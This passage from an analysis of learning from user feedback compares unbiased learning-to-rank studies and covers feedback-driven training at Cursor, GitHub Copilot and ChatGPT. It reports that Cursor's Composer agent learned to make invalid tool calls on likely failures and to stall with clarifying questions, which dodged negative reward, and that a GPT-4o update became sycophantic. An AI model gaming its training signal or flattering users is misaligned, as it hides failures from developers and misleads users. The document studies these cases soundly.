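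To estimate the third factor, they train an ordinary dual-learning ranker and check whether users tend to click the result it scores highest. A small neural network then converts any mismatch into a propensity. On the expert ratings, DualIPW scored 0.5020, compared with 0.4948 for the naive model and 0.4952 for dual learning. Using only the query-level correction gave 0.4990, so correcting for position contributed less than the new factor.

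The gain supports the idea that users stop once they are satisfied, but it doesn't show that the propensities are correct. Yu and colleagues trained only on sessions with at least one click, so their data can't show how often a list gets no clicks. The network's propensities for the ten possible click positions also have to add up to one. In practice, the propensities work as learned weights, and the proof that DualIPW is unbiased applies only if they match the true probabilities.

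The studies' scores aren't directly comparable because they used different data and inputs:

| | Hager and colleagues | De Haan and Hager | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1.8 million sessions, with or without clicks | A quarter of a similar click dataset | 485,342 sessions, all with clicks and ten results |
| Inputs | Language-model features or word-matching features | Both together | 14 features, including BM25 and a language model's relevance score |
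| Queries with expert ratings used for testing | 6,985 | Full set | 5,201 |
| Change from correction | −1.5% to +1.5% (pointwise, new features) | +2.5% (two-tower) | +1.5% (DualIPW) |

In Yu and colleagues' setup, the naive model beat BM25 by 0.4948 to 0.4769, whereas in the 2024 reanalysis BM25 beat every click-trained model. The difference is most likely due to the ready-made relevance score among Yu and colleagues' inputs. Their result shows that a correction can slightly improve an already good ranker, but it doesn't overturn the reanalysis, which found gains of similar size that appeared or disappeared depending on the method.

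Propensity ratio scoring, which had helped on Gmail, did worst in their comparison, at 0.4085. It gives most weight to the unclicked results that users probably saw, but on Baidu those are the top results, which are often relevant even when nobody clicks them.

### Testing the explanations

The least likely explanation is that documents rarely changed position. Hager and colleagues estimated position bias in four ways, three of which compared clicks on the same document in different positions, and the estimates broadly agreed. This also rules out the possibility that Baidu's users have no position bias. The agreement isn't conclusive, because Baidu probably moved documents for reasons related to the search, not at random. In their 2025 work on two-tower models, Hager and colleagues still list documents that never change position as a possible cause of failure in production systems.

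A wrong user model probably explains part of the result, given DualIPW's gain and the frequency of single clicks. *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Mao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested a broader model that also accounts for features such as a result's height and whether it contains a video. Its algorithm infers from the log which features affect clicks, then removes those effects. The algorithm raised DCG@10 from 6.170 to 6.410, but it was built on the original language model, and 6.410 is still below the score for random order. This gain is therefore poor evidence that a richer user model produces a good ranking.

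Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines for expert raters can also conflict with users' judgments. For example, users may care most about authority in medical queries, while the general guidelines favour timely documents. A correction could then recover users' preferences more accurately without raising its score on the expert ratings.

But clicks and expert ratings agree well in some cases. In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) compared rankers trained on clicks with rankers trained on a language model's relevance labels. On TianGong-ST, a log from the Chinese search engine Sogou, they scored the top result for frequent queries against expert ratings. The best click-trained ranker scored 0.923 and the best label-trained one 0.833. The naive model, trained on uncorrected clicks, scored 0.922, so correcting the clicks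 contributed almost none of the advantage. On less common queries, the labels usually worked better.

The documents the models have to rank also differ from those in the log. The log contains only the top results that Baidu displayed, but the experts also rated documents from as far down as 990th place, and rated 55% of all documents as bad. Models trained on clicks therefore learn to choose among mostly good results and then have to reject many poor ones. This would explain why the imitation of Baidu's ranker had a DCG@10 of only 7.33, well below BM25, a simple word-matching formula. Baidu's real ranker is unlikely to be worse than BM25, so the imitation probably scored poorly because it learned only from the top ten results and can't sort the rest.

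Yu and colleagues found some direct support for this on TianGong-ST. Adding clearly irrelevant documents to the training data helped click-trained rankers reject irrelevant documents and order relevant ones. They used only ten such documents, so the evidence is preliminary.

The best-supported explanation for the lack of consistent gains is that the effects of features and loss functions obscure those of the corrections, since they were several times larger in a controlled comparison. As for why the corrections have so little effect, the evidence favours the mismatch between the log and the expert-rated test, with an incomplete user model as a second cause. The dataset doesn't include clicks and expert ratings for the same results, so it can't be used to separate disagreement between users and experts from the difference in documents.

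### Code suggestions in Cursor

Companies that make generative products usually avoid the problem by collecting more than kept outputs. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues train Tab on both accepted and rejected suggestions. They use a policy gradient method, which lets the model vary its suggestions, then makes high-reward suggestions more likely and low-reward ones less likely.

The calculation is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor gives users the new version and collects fresh data. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours and avoids the need to correct for an older model's choices.

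The new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If users gave both versions equal opportunities to make suggestions, the total number accepted rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Nearly all the improvement therefore came from not showing suggestions that users would have rejected, which could not be seen in a record of accepted suggestions alone.

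Even when logs record which suggestions were shown, someone has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, which records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who pauses to read a good suggestion may therefore count as having rejected it.

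### Finished code and accepted code in Copilot

GitHub tried something close to training on kept outputs when it built next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next change. GitHub's *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025) explains that the first version learned from pull requests, which contain finished code submitted for review. That version tended not to edit unfinished code, often suggested nothing, and performed worse than a general language model without this training.

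GitHub attributes the failure partly to the lack of negative examples and abandoned edits. Pull requests also don't show the order in which programmers made their changes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the harm done by the missing negatives. Recordings of volunteers' editing sessions worked better. GitHub then refined the model with reinforcement learning, using a large language model to grade its suggestions. It used acceptance by real users mainly to choose between finished versions.

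The company published the change in each measure when it compared a new release with the one already in use. The last column multiplies the first two, treating them as relative changes:

| Release in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate of hiding suggestions | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
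| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

Someone who saw only accepted suggestions would conclude that the May release changed nothing and that the November release made the product slightly worse. The records of displayed and hidden suggestions show why GitHub considered both releases improvements.

For ordinary code completion, GitHub also measures how much accepted code programmers keep. GitHub's *The road to better completions* (2025) reports 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate. Neither figure measures whether the code was correct.

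### Missing failures in Composer

A case from March 2026 shows that a model can learn to influence which of its outputs are recorded. Cursor trains Composer, its coding agent, on users' responses and can release an improved version every five hours. In a randomised comparison, Jackson and colleagues found that the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses were also 10.3% faster, which may have contributed to both changes.

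Composer sometimes has to call tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

In another case, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Staff could find both problems because their data included the broken calls and the questions, which produced no usable edits and so would have been missing from a record of kept edits.

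### Thumbs up and down in ChatGPT

Negative feedback doesn't guarantee a good result either. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

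The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, described this signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledged that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Willison quotes the company as saying that each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. OpenAI's account therefore doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

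*The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025) reports that OpenAI released the model after positive results from users in randomised comparisons, although some expert testers thought it seemed slightly off. OpenAI's standard evaluations had also missed the problem.

Unlike kept-only data, ratings record users' opinions directly, including explicit dislikes. They are still selective because few users give them. But correcting for who gives ratings would not necessarily have prevented the sycophancy in GPT‑4o, because people may sincerely like a flattering answer when they read it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.
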